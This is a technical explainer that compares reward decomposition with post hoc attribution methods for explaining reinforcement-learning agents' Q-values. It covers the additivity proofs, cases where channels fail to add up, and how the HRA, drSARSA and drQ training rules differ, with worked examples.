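# Reward decomposition compared with post hoc attribution for explaining Q-values

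## Q-values and two ways to explain them

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, takes actions in an environment, receives numerical rewards and penalties, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Many agents choose between actions by comparing Q-values. An action's Q-value is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows a given policy afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. Because a Q-value is a single number, it doesn't show the mix of gains and losses behind it. Reward decomposition and post hoc attribution are two ways to recover some of this information. Reward decomposition trains the agent to keep a separate estimate for each source of reward. Post hoc attribution takes a trained network and divides its output among its inputs or parts.

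*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) introduces the problem with a racing game in which a car swerves. The swerve may earn reward by bringing the car closer to the goal, or it may avoid the penalty for hitting an obstacle. In both cases the agent swerved because swerving had the highest Q-value, so the Q-value alone is not enough to tell which reason applied.

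Suppose, for example, that in each of two cars, swerving has a Q-value of 8 and driving straight has a Q-value of 5. In the first car, expected crash penalties are 2 points for either action, but expected progress is 10 points for swerving and 7 for driving straight, so the car swerves to make more progress. In the second car, expected progress is 9 points for either action, but expected crash penalties are 1 point for swerving and 4 for driving straight, so the car swerves to avoid a crash. An observer who has only the Q-values cannot tell the two cars apart.

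### States, actions, rewards and Q-values

A state describes the agent's situation at one moment. For the racing car, it might list position, speed and distance to the nearest obstacle, each of which is a feature. An action is a move the agent can make in that state. After each action, the environment returns a reward, a number that may be negative, set by a rule the designer wrote. A policy, usually written π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action.

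The discount factor, γ, sets how much future rewards count. It normally lies between 0 and 1, and each further step into the future multiplies a reward by γ once more. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts as 10 × 0.9³, or 7.29. The Q-value of action *a* in state *s* under policy π is then

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t \;\middle|\; s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a,\ \pi\right]$$

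where $r_t$ is the reward at step *t*. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over everything that chance might bring, since the same action can turn out differently on different occasions.

Under this formula, a Q-value is a forecast of reward over the whole future, so an action that earns no immediate reward can still have a high Q-value, and the reasons for choosing it may lie many steps ahead. A Q-value also depends on the policy. For example, braking before a bend has a higher Q-value if the car then drives carefully than if it accelerates into a wall. An explanation therefore has to be about the Q-values of the policy the agent actually follows.

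Most of the agents discussed here follow the greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest overall Q-value. During training they also take some random actions to find out what those actions lead to.

In a small maze, a program can store every Q-value in a table. A racing game or a video game has far too many states for that, so a neural network estimates the Q-values instead. The network takes the features of the state as input and, in the standard design, outputs one estimate per action. A head is the layer or group of layers at the end of a network that produces such a set of outputs, and one network can have several heads that share its earlier layers.

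In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to drive on a simulated highway. The agent could move left, move right, speed up, slow down or do nothing, so an ordinary network would output five Q-values, one for each action. Their network had three heads with five outputs each, one head for the reward from changing lanes, one for speeding up and one for keeping to the right-most lane. Each named part of the total reward is a reward channel, a head trained to predict a single channel is a Q-head, and its outputs are channel Q-values. For each action, the three channel Q-values add up to the overall Q-value, and the agent takes the action with the highest sum. A person can inspect all fifteen channel Q-values to see how each reward channel contributed to the choice.

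Erwig, Fern and colleagues (2018) point out in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition* that, without reward decomposition, the only explanation for choosing action A over B may be the trivial one that A has the higher predicted reward. Their example is an agent that collects fruit on a grid where lightning can strike and end the game. In one position, moving right has the highest Q-value. The agent might be heading for a particular fruit or avoiding an area where lightning is common, and the Q-values for the four directions are consistent with both explanations.

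### What receives the credit, and when

Explaining a Q-value involves two choices that writers often conflate. The first is whether to credit a source of reward, such as a crash penalty, or an input feature, such as the distance to an obstacle. The second is whether to use an explanation that depends on something built in during training or one that can be added to a finished agent.

The usual terms, "intrinsic" and "post hoc", describe only when an explanation method is introduced, not whether it credits rewards or inputs. *TREX* (2026), a paper on agents with several objectives, gives the common definitions: intrinsic methods build agents that are interpretable by design, and post hoc methods generate explanations for an agent after its training. Septon and colleagues use the same labels to contrast reward decomposition, which they class as intrinsic, with saliency maps, which highlight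 the influential parts of the input and which they class as post hoc. The contrast is accurate, but the two methods differ in both timing and what they credit. Reward decomposition credits rewards and needs special training, while the saliency maps credit inputs and need no such training. Explanations by reward can also be produced after training, and explanations by input can be built in, though a reader could easily conclude otherwise from this contrast.

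Attribution to inputs can be built into an agent. In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) gave an agent for Atari video games an attention mechanism, which assigns weights to parts of the screen and passes on mainly the parts with high weights. The agent has to choose its actions from what is passed on, so the weights show directly which information it used. The agent still performed competitively with the leading models of the time.

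*Reward-Conditioned Attention* (2026) reads the attention weights of a driving agent in the same way and relates them to the reward. It compared networks with the same architecture and training data but different reward rules. In 16 of the 26 scenarios that qualified for the comparison, a network trained with penalties for coming close to a collision gave other road users on average 151 percent more attention during collision-free stretches than a network trained on a minimal reward. The choice of reward therefore affects which inputs an agent attends to. Attention weights are still a loose kind of credit, because they are shares of attention rather than points of a Q-value. A heavy weight on the car ahead does not show how large a penalty the agent expects from it.

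Reward decomposition can be added after an agent is trained. *CrystalBox* (Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, 2023) does this for a controller that picks the picture quality of the next few seconds of a streamed video. The reward combines picture quality with penalties for changes in quality and for stalling. *CrystalBox* leaves the controller unchanged and trains a second model to predict the three parts of the controller's future reward separately.

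Patel and colleagues open with an example that compares two post hoc explanations, one based on input features and the other on predicted rewards. In two situations with very similar histories, the controller chose medium quality in one and high quality in the other. The researchers first applied LIME, which fits a simple linear model around a single input to find the features that matter most there. In both situations, and for both actions, the top features were recent transmission times, chunk sizes and the state of the playback buffer. An operator could learn from this what kind of information mattered, but not why the choices differed. The predicted rewards did show a difference, because high quality carried an expected stalling penalty in the first situation but not in the second. This is a single pair of situations, picked to motivate the method, and the researchers only hypothesise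 that other feature-based methods would fare as LIME did. Still, it shows that an operator can learn quite different things from two post hoc explanations.

*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) offers both kinds of explanation in one tool. A user asks questions in ordinary language about a trained controller that regulates the water levels in four connected tanks. Depending on the question, the tool assigns credit to the measured state variables or splits the expected future reward into its parts. Neither method requires retraining the controller, but splitting the reward requires a simulator that can predict what happens next.

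The remaining combination, assigning credit to inputs after training, is the most familiar. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Here the players are the features of the state, which for an agent on a grid might be its two coordinates. This method still requires choosing which number to divide. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes an agent's behaviour (the probability that it takes an action), the outcome (the reward it can expect to collect) and its prediction of that outcome. A learned Q-value is a prediction and can be wrong, so an attribution that accounts for it perfectly may still be a poor guide to the actual outcome.

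| What receives the credit | Built in during training | Added after training |
|---|---|---|
| A source of reward | Septon and colleagues: a highway agent with separate outputs for changing lanes, speeding up and keeping right | Patel and colleagues: a video controller's choice, split into quality, quality changes and stalling |
| An input feature | Mott and colleagues: an Atari agent whose attention weights mark the parts of the screen it used | Beechey and colleagues: credit shared between the two coordinates of an agent on a grid |

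Researchers disagree about how to classify reward decomposition. Puiutta and Veith (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, list the paper by Juozapaitis and colleagues as post hoc and global, where global means explaining an agent's behaviour as a whole. Septon and colleagues call the same method intrinsic and local. Septon and colleagues have the better case on scope, because the method compares two actions in a single state.

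Reward decomposition is hard to classify by timing because it meets neither of Puiutta and Veith's definitions. They reserve "intrinsic" for models whose complexity the designer has restricted, such as decision trees, and a deep network with several heads is not simple in that sense. They describe post hoc methods as building a second, simpler model after training, and reward decomposition has no second model. It makes more sense to count the method as built in, because the numbers in the bar chart exist only if the agent learns them during training, even if someone draws the chart long afterward.

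Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the dispute by sorting methods according to the part of the agent they explain. They put reward decomposition under the learning process and the decision problem, separate from feature importance. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning: Targets, Methods and Needs*, also separates explanations based on features from those based on rewards. Among methods that explain a single action, the survey lists 54 works on feature importance. Of these, 15 use built-in attention and 13 use SHAP, a family of approximations to Shapley values, so the group includes both intrinsic and post hoc methods. Only 10 works explain an action by its expected reward, and 8 of those use reward decomposition. Anyone looking for an explanation of a Q-value is therefore far more likely to find one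 based on inputs.

For the racing car, attribution would often give the wrong kind of explanation. It might show that the distance to the obstacle had a large influence on the Q-value for swerving, but not whether the car swerved to avoid a crash or to make progress. The obstacle also blocks the way to the goal, so its distance would matter even to a car that cared only about progress. The channel Q-values would distinguish between these reasons, but they would not show which features influenced the crash estimate, which an engineer who suspects a faulty sensor needs to know.

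The two methods can be combined. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent for a simple strategy game with a separate network for each reward channel, and saliency maps computed for each channel Q-value. A viewer could see how much damage to friendly forts the agent predicted and which objects on the map that prediction was most sensitive to.

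### From faster learning to explanation

Researchers split rewards for other purposes well before anyone used the split to explain an agent. In 2003 Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars published Q-decomposition, in which several learning agents each handle a share of the total reward while one central policy picks the action. van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) used the idea to speed up learning in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*. An estimate for one piece of fruit depends on fewer features than an estimate for the whole game, so a network can learn it more easily. Their agent, which they described as a single agent with multiple heads, reached above-human scores at Ms. Pac-Man. In return for easier learning, they accepted a policy that was good but generally not optimal. At Oregon State University, Erwig and colleagues (2018) turned to explanation. They asked programmers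 to label each reward with a type, and used the labels to show the advantages an agent expected from one action over another. Juozapaitis and colleagues followed in 2019 with training rules meant to make the separate estimates trustworthy as explanations. They wrote that no earlier work had studied reward decomposition mainly for explanation, even though Erwig, Fern and Koul had worked on both papers. Anderson and colleagues, from the same university, date the change to 2018. More recently, *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026) builds the Q-values of football players' actions from separate, weighted forecasts of tactical reward features, so that an analyst can see what each feature contributes.

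## Splitting a reward into channels that add up

Reward decomposition assumes that the total reward at every step is a weighted sum of the rewards from separate channels. When this holds, Q-values split in the same way, which takes a few lines to prove. Some goals do not have this form, and a goal that does can usually be split in many ways, so someone has to choose the channels.

### Why the Q-values add up

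Let $R_c(s,a)$ be the reward from channel *c* for taking action *a* in state *s*, and let $w_c$ be a fixed weight on that channel. The assumption is

$$R(s,a) = \sum_{c} w_c R_c(s,a)$$

Let $Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the channel Q-value, computed from channel *c*'s rewards alone. Putting the weighted sum into the definition of a Q-value gives

$$
\begin{aligned}
Q^{\pi}(s,a) &= \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} \sum_{c} w_c R_c(s_t,a_t)\right] \\
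&= \sum_{c} w_c\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R_c(s_t,a_t)\right] = \sum_{c} w_c\, Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)
\end{aligned}
$$

where every expectation assumes the same start and the same policy. The first line replaces the reward with its parts. The second uses the linearity of expectation, which means that the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. This is true even when the parts are correlated. A racing car may make its fastest progress on exactly the runs where it crashes, and average progress plus average crash penalties still equals the average total. (With finitely many channels, bounded rewards and γ below 1, the infinite sums converge, so changing their order does no harm.)

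The proof concerns a single policy, π, so every channel's Q-value must be computed under π, even for a channel that π neglects. Suppose two pieces of fruit, each worth 10 points, lie at opposite ends of a corridor, and the agent has time to reach only one. If each channel's Q-value were computed under a policy that pursues only that channel's fruit, the Q-values would add up to 20, which no policy can earn. Russell and Zimdars showed in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* that separate learners that make this kind of assumption produce worse behaviour overall.

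MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) prove the same result in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They also point out that, because the weights sit outside the channel Q-values, a designer can work out what the current policy would be worth if fuel cost twice as much, without retraining. This works only for the current policy, because an agent that optimised the new weights might act differently and would then have to relearn its channel Q-values.

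MacGlashan and colleagues argue that a linear sum is less restrictive than it sounds, because each channel may itself be a non-linear function of the state. For example, a crash penalty can grow with the square of the car's speed, since the proof does not depend on how $R_c$ is calculated. They add that many environments already sum their rewards, including all eight in their benchmark. In a simulated lunar lander, the reward sums terms for landing, crashing, engine use, tilt, position, velocity and contact between each leg and the ground.

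The sum can also be split by time. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) require the reward to be a linear function of its components, then forecast how much each component will contribute at each future step. A user can see whether a predicted crash penalty would come soon or much later.

### Where the sum breaks down

A channel can be a non-linear function of what happens at one moment, but this doesn't help when the goal combines channels non-linearly after their rewards have accumulated. Suppose an agent serves two goals and its designer cares about whichever turns out worse. Action A yields (10, 0) or (0, 10) with equal chance, and action B always yields (4, 4). The expected channel values are 5 and 5 for A, and 4 and 4 for B, so A looks better if the designer takes the minimum of these expected values. But every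 run of A leaves one goal with nothing, so the expected minimum is 0 for A and 4 for B, which makes B the better choice.

*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) describes situations that suit each calculation. A company that processes many videos every day can reasonably judge a policy by its average power use and average delay. A patient undergoing a single course of treatment cares how that course turns out. The two calculations agree for a linear combination because applying a linear function before or after taking the expectation gives the same result, which is not generally true of non-linear functions (*AETDICE*, 2026).

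An agent that maximises the expected minimum chooses B, yet a bar chart of channel values shows A ahead in both channels. Each bar is a correct forecast, but any sum of them with positive weights favours the wrong action, A. An agent that maximises the minimum of the expected values does choose A, but the chart still doesn't add up, because A leads by 1 point in each channel, or 2 in total, and by only 1 on the minimum. This matters for proposals such as Steven Byrnes's suggestion of a minimum over channels. Explaining a non-linear combination requires another way to divide the credit, such as integrated gradients, which adds up a model's gradients along a path from a baseline input to the actual one.

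A designer can avoid the problem by writing a single reward that leads to the same choices, but only if the goal amounts to a linear weighting of the channels. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove this in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* for rewards that depend only on the current state and action. Ranking policies by their lowest expected channel value doesn't meet this condition unless one channel is never above the others under any policy, in which case only that channel matters. The intuition is that an agent repeatedly choosing between a point for one goal and a point for the other should help whichever goal is behind, so its best action depends on what it has already collected.

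The theorem concerns rewards that must rank all policies correctly, including mediocre ones. Skalse and Abate chose this standard because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment. They also show that for any single policy, some Markovian reward makes it optimal, at least when the policy is deterministic and ignores the past. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes a risk-sensitive case where even this easier task is impossible, because every optimal policy depends on the past.

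These results bear on a dispute over whether one number can represent an agent's goals. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued in 2021 that a single, or scalar, reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and attitudes to risk. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, answered that weighted combinations leave out some good compromises. For example, three policies might be worth (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two objectives. If the weights sum to 1, the balanced policy is always worth 4 and the better of the other two is worth at least 5, so no weighting selects the balanced one. Reward decomposition makes trade-offs visible, but it cannot represent every trade-off a designer might want because the agent still acts on the sum of the channels.

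Clipping channels separately can also stop them from adding up to the agent's reward. DQN, an early deep-learning agent for Atari games, clipped every reward to the range from −1 to 1 because games use very different scoring scales. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) notes that this kept DQN from distinguishing between eating a ghost and eating a pellet in Ms. Pac-Man. Suppose a step brings +3 for progress and −2.5 for fuel. The total is 0.5, which clipping leaves unchanged. If the designer clips the channels separately, they become +1 and −1 and sum to 0, so Q-heads trained on them describe a different goal from the original agent's.

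Dividing every channel by the same constant avoids this mismatch. A designer who needs to keep the clipped total can instead shrink all channels in proportion. For example, if clipping cuts a total of 4 to 1, channels of +3 and +1 become 0.75 and 0.25. But the same event then earns different amounts depending on what else happened in that step. However the clipped total is split, clipping also changes what the agent learns to maximise. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that if every non-zero reward is larger than 1, an agent trained on clipped rewards maximises how often it scores, regardless of the size of the score.

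Some rewards depend on two conditions holding together. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points only if a parcel arrives both on time and undamaged. A punctuality channel and a care channel can't sum to this reward. They would have to total 0 whenever the parcel is late, damaged or both, and algebra then forces them to total 0 for a punctual, intact parcel as well. The designer can fix this by giving the combination its own channel. Mertens and colleagues describe the general version, in which the designer adds a non-linear combination of the existing features as an extra feature with a weight of 1. This restores additivity, but the new channel explains less because it covers both conditions without dividing the credit between them. A Shapley value would give each condition 5 points, since neither earns anything alone.

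The remedy works for combinations that the program can calculate at each step. Mertens and colleagues illustrate the limit with a work schedule for three employees who handle toxic substances. Harm from one day's dose can be a channel, since the program can apply the dose-response curve before adding anything up. Harm from a month's total dose cannot be calculated from a single day's dose, because the curve applies to the total. If the state includes a running total, the program can include a penalty for the whole month's harm in the last day's reward, but the penalty still appears as one bar, with no breakdown by day or employee.

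The proof also used one discount factor for all channels. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows what can happen when they differ. An agent chooses each day between play, worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work, worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted totals gives these values:

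| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. Tomorrow the agent faces the same table and plays again, so it ends up playing every day, which is the worst of the four plans. This can happen even when its channel values are perfectly accurate. For an agent that will always play, playing today is worth 1.0, all from play. Working today and playing from tomorrow is worth 0.8, with 0.3 from work and 0.5 from play. The bars add up to a higher total for playing today, but they don't show that another policy is worth three times as much. With a common discount factor, an agent that checked every action against accurate Q-values could not get stuck in this way.

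Pitis proves that the problem is general. If channels may have any discount factors, no rule for combining them satisfies a short list of conditions, one of which is that the agent's preferences today about tomorrow match the preferences it will have tomorrow. The conditions can be met if the discount factors are equal, or if each channel has one extra number that tracks how its weight has changed. With these extra numbers, a day of play lowers the weight on play to 0.5 and the weight on work to 0.9. Working from then on is worth 2.70, against 2.68 for one more day of play, so the agent keeps to its plan. A chart for such an agent would have to show the current weights, because the same channel values can support different actions on different days.

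### One agent, many possible splits

Even when the channel rewards add up to the total reward, the agent's behaviour doesn't determine how to divide it. If both weights equal 1, adding any function $f(s,a)$ to one channel's reward and subtracting it from another's leaves the total reward unchanged at every step. The first channel's Q-value rises by the expected discounted sum of $f$ and the second falls by the same amount, which changes the bars in the explanation. The overall Q-value stays the same, and so does the greedy policy.

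If *f* is a constant, every action's bars shift by the same amount and comparisons between actions stay the same. Otherwise the explanation can change. In the racing car example, the car swerved for 3 more points of expected progress. If those points came from a bonus for getting past an obstacle, the designer could reasonably count the bonus as progress or as safe driving.

| Channel | Swerve | Drive straight | Difference |
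|---|---|---|---|
| Progress, including the bonus | 10 | 7 | +3 |
| Safety, without the bonus | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Progress, without the bonus | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Safety, including the bonus | 1 | −2 | +3 |

The car appears to swerve to get ahead if the bonus is in the progress channel, but for safety if the bonus is in the safety channel. Both charts add up exactly to the agent's preference, so both are sound explanations. Soundness guarantees the arithmetic, but a reader also needs to know which events each channel covers.

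Grimm and Singh (2019), in *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*, note that any reward can be split in infinitely many ways, some of them useless. Two valid splits are giving each of *n* channels an equal share of every reward and putting the whole reward in one channel and zero in the rest. Neither adds any information to the original Q-value.

### Where the channels come from

The simplest source of channels is the program that calculates the reward. For their benchmark, MacGlashan and colleagues left the environments' rewards unchanged and only exposed terms that the code already added together. Channels obtained this way have names and definitions that anyone can check against the code, but they may not match what the designer ultimately wants. The lunar lander's rewards for staying upright and approaching the pad slowly exist to guide learning, so a large bar for tilt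 may reflect a training aid more than a real goal.

The environment's reward code may also omit part of what the agent maximises. The learning algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues adapted gives the agent a bonus, separate from the game's reward, for keeping its actions somewhat random. They made this bonus an extra channel so that the bars would sum to the quantity the agent was maximising.

When the reward code returns only a total, a language model can rewrite it to return the parts separately. *TalkToAgent*, a question-answering tool by Kim and colleagues, gives GPT-4.1 the Python code of the reward function and a description of the system. The model has to return a new function that lists each part with a short name. If the new code fails to run, a second copy of the model, acting as a debugger, reads the error message and suggests a correction, and the first copy tries again.

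For the four water tanks, the reward is minus the sum of three terms: 100 times the squared error in one lower tank's level, the same for the other lower tank, and the squared change in the pump settings. The tool turned these into three named channels and ran the trained controller in a simulator to forecast each channel's future reward. At one moment when the target levels had changed, the forecast showed a large early penalty for the second tank's error that soon shrank, and some penalty for moving the pumps. The tool's written answer was that the controller was moving the pumps despite the penalty to bring the second tank back to its target quickly.

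This reward is easy to split because its formula is already a sum of terms with clear meanings. Even here the split involves a choice, since the pump term sums over two pumps and could have been two channels. Kim and colleagues measured how often the tool matched a question to the right kind of explanation (97.5 percent at best) and how reliably it wrote alternative control policies, but they did not measure how accurately it split rewards. A basic check would run the old and new functions on the same data and compare the totals. This would catch missing terms and wrong signs, but not a misleading name.

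If the reward code is unavailable, an algorithm may be able to learn channels from the total reward, but it needs a criterion for choosing among the infinitely many valid splits. Grimm and Singh require that an agent can pursue each channel without collecting the others' rewards, and that no channel is empty. Their network assigns each channel a share of the reward in every state, and the shares sum to 1. Other networks learn a policy for each channel, and the method adjusts the shares so that each policy collects much of its own channel's reward and little of the other channels' rewards.

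They first tried this on a five-by-five grid with a reward in each corner. With two channels, the method separated one half of the grid from the other. With three, it put the top corners together and gave each bottom corner its own channel, and with four, every corner had its own. But in one of the four-channel runs they show, all four rewards collapsed into a single channel, and in another, three did. Giving extra weight to the channels closest to becoming empty made such failures much rarer.

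A less obvious drawback of using shares is that all the channels in any state have the same sign as the total, because every share is positive. If a step brings +3 for progress and −2.5 for fuel, the total is 0.5, and the method can only divide that 0.5 into smaller gains. It cannot recover a benefit and a cost that occur together, and users often want to see that trade-off.

Grimm and Singh's method also needs an environment that can restart from any chosen state. *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) removed that requirement. Its network predicts a range of possible returns for each channel and combines them into a prediction for the total, which it compares with the rewards received. An added training term favours channels that would lead to different actions. On six Atari games, the agent learned better than Rainbow, a leading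 agent of the time that used the same total reward. In Seaquest, a submarine game, one channel mainly reflected rescuing divers and refilling oxygen, and the other reflected shooting sharks. When the shark channel alone chose the actions, the submarine attacked aggressively and soon ran out of oxygen. This is good evidence that the channels differ meaningfully, although Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the individual rewards they derive for each channel are arbitrary, since only the total is observed.

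Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) use the state to guide the split in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. For each channel, a mask hides most of the state, and a network predicts that channel's reward from what is left. The predictions have to sum to the actual reward, and other training terms limit how much of the state each channel uses and discourage channels from using the same parts. Without these terms, the network could assign the whole reward to one channel.

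Lu and colleagues tested the masks by counting how often the agent chose the same action from the masked state as from the full one. In Gopher, where a farmer earns points for hitting a gopher and filling its holes, the terms that encourage small and separate masks raised agreement from about 80 to 85 percent. In Ms. Pac-Man, the same terms lowered it from 88 to 66 percent. The researchers report that the method has difficulty when rewards depend on each other, as in Ms. Pac-Man, where eating an energy pill makes the ghosts edible. The points for pills and ghosts still add up, but the method tries to separate the parts of the screen that each reward depends on, and these parts overlap.

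Learned channels also come without labels. Lu and colleagues checked by hand which of their Gopher channels corresponded to hitting the gopher. Lin and colleagues interpreted their Seaquest channels by watching the agent play and computing saliency maps for each channel. A learned channel's label therefore depends on someone's interpretation after training, and for Seaquest partly on post hoc attribution.

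## Training one Q-head per reward channel

After the designer chooses the channels, the agent learns a Q-value for each channel, for every action in every state. To be useful for explanation, these values should predict each channel's future reward under the greedy policy, because the agent follows that policy after training. Researchers have mainly used three training rules: Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), decomposed-reward SARSA (drSARSA) and decomposed-reward Q-learning (drQ). All three train one Q-head per channel, and the agent chooses actions by summing the heads. The rules differ only in which next action the update assumes, but this difference can determine whether an agent collects its reward or stands still forever.

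### One update, three next actions

An agent can't wait for the whole future to unfold before it learns from an action, so these methods build each estimate partly from other estimates. Suppose the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, receives reward $r_c$ from channel *c* and arrives in state *s′*. The update moves the old estimate part of the way towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next step:

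$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_c(s,a) + \alpha\left[r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a')\right]$$

The learning rate, α, sets how far each update moves the estimate toward its target. If the episode ends at *s′*, the target is $r_c$ alone. Otherwise, the target also depends on the next action, *a′*, and over many updates the head learns the value of the policy that selects *a′*.

| Rule | Next action *a′* in the update | Policy whose value the head learns |
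|---|---|---|
| HRA | The action with the highest value in that head | The best policy for that channel alone |
| drSARSA | The action the exploring agent actually takes | The exploring policy, random moves included |
| drQ | The action with the highest sum over all heads | The greedy policy |

Juozapaitis and colleagues write HRA, drSARSA and drQ as a single algorithm in which only the line that sets the next action, *a′*, differs. HRA trains each head as if its channel were the only reward. drSARSA is based on SARSA, an older method named after the sequence it learns from: state, action, reward, state, action. The last action is sometimes random because the agent explores during training. In drQ, every head uses the same next action, the one that is best for the sum, whether or not the agent takes it. Juozapaitis and colleagues adapted drQ from a 2004 method by Jelle Kok and Nikos Vlassis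 for teams of cooperating agents, replacing the agents with reward channels.

### Gold, treasure or waiting

Suppose an agent has a single state and three actions. It can take gold worth 10 points or treasure worth 9, and either choice ends the episode. It can also wait, which earns nothing and leaves it in the same state. The discount factor is 0.9, and the agent has one head for gold and one for treasure. The best policy is to take the gold immediately.

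All three rules give the same channel Q-values for the actions that end the episode, but they differ on waiting. With the gold channel listed first, taking gold is worth (10, 0) and taking treasure is worth (0, 9).

Under drQ, taking the gold has the highest summed value after a wait, so both heads use that action to compute the value of waiting. The gold head's value for waiting is 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the treasure head's is 0.9 × 0 = 0. The total of 9 is less than the 10 for taking the gold immediately, so the agent takes the gold.

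Under HRA, the gold head's own best next action is to take gold, which again gives 9. But the treasure head's own best next action is to take treasure, which gives 0.9 × 9, or 8.1. Waiting now totals 17.1, more than either prize. The agent waits, returns to the same state with the same values, and waits again, so it never earns anything.

For drSARSA, suppose the agent picks uniformly among the three actions in 30 percent of its decisions and otherwise takes the gold. It then takes gold 80 percent of the time, treasure 10 percent and waits 10 percent. If *x* and *y* are the gold and treasure heads' values for waiting, then

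$$x = 0.9\,(0.8 \times 10 + 0.1x) \approx 7.9 \qquad y = 0.9\,(0.1 \times 9 + 0.1y) \approx 0.9$$

| Rule | Gold head | Treasure head | Total for waiting | What the greedy agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| drQ | 9.0 | 0.0 | 9.0 | Takes the gold |
| HRA | 9.0 | 8.1 | 17.1 | Waits forever |
| drSARSA | 7.9 | 0.9 | 8.8 | Takes the gold |

A chart of HRA's values would show waiting as giving up 1 point of gold for 8.1 points of treasure. This explanation is sound because the parts add up exactly to the preference of 7.1 that the agent computed. But soundness only means that the bars match the agent's own estimates, and these estimates are wrong because an agent that waits forever gets no gold and no treasure.

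HRA's channel Q-values can be wrong even when the agent behaves well, so good scores don't prove that the bars are right. In this example, waiting has the higher total under HRA only if 19γ is greater than 10, which requires a discount factor above about 0.53. With γ at 0.5, HRA gives waiting a total of 9.5, and the agent correctly takes the gold. But HRA's channel Q-values for waiting are (5, 4.5), while the greedy policy's are (5, 0).

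The drSARSA agent also makes the right choice, but for a partly wrong reason. Its values imply that taking the gold now, compared with waiting, gains 2.1 points of gold and loses 0.9 points of treasure. The greedy agent would never have taken the treasure, so it loses none by taking the gold. drQ correctly gives a gain of 1 point of gold and no difference in treasure.

### What HRA was for

MacGlashan and colleagues proved that channel Q-values add up when they all describe the same policy, but under HRA they generally describe different ones. Van Seijen and colleagues trained the heads this way because they wanted faster learning, and they knowingly accepted a less than optimal policy in return. They bet that a network could learn an easy target well enough to outperform one that learned the correct target poorly.

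"Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning" tested its method, HRA, on a ten-by-ten grid where an agent had to collect five fruits placed at random among ten possible locations. HRA, with one head per location, learned clearly better than DQN, which used the same network but learned from the total reward. HRA improved further when each head received only the agent's position and whether its own fruit was present, while DQN got worse with the same restricted network.

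In 2017, HRA scored 25,304 points in Ms. Pac-Man from the game's fixed start, against 15,693 for a human player and 6,673 for the best earlier learning agent. From varied starting points it scored 23,770, against 15,375 for the human and 2,251 for the best earlier agent. The researchers gave separate heads to pellets, fruits and ghosts, and built these heads from almost 1,800 small forecasts, each about reaching one location in the maze. Each forecast involved only about a thousand states, compared with around 10⁷⁷ for the full game. HRA trained on about 150 million frames of play, compared with 800 million for the baseline the researchers trained themselves.

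These scores are weaker evidence for the rule in the table than they look. The Ms. Pac-Man forecasts and the best version of HRA on the fruit grid both assumed random future moves. Channel Q-values add up under this assumption because every head describes the same random policy. In the gold example they would be about (4.3, 3.9) for waiting, so the agent would take the gold, but a chart of them would show the expected returns of an agent that acts at random. The best Ms. Pac-Man agent also didn't choose its moves by a plain sum of channel Q-values. It rescaled the heads that earned points before adding the ghost penalties, because otherwise the penalties outweighed the value of the last few pellets and the agent had trouble finishing levels.

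Four members of the HRA team analysed the waiting problem in the same year. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, call a state an attractor if

$$\gamma \sum_c \max_a Q_c(s,a) \;>\; \max_a \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

where each $Q_c$ comes from HRA's rule. The left side is what waiting seems to be worth when every head plans its own best next move. The right side is the best total from any single action other than staying put. In the gold example the sides are 17.1 and 10, because taking the gold is the best alternative to waiting. Russell and Zimdars had already named the underlying error the illusion of control, and *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses both terms for it.

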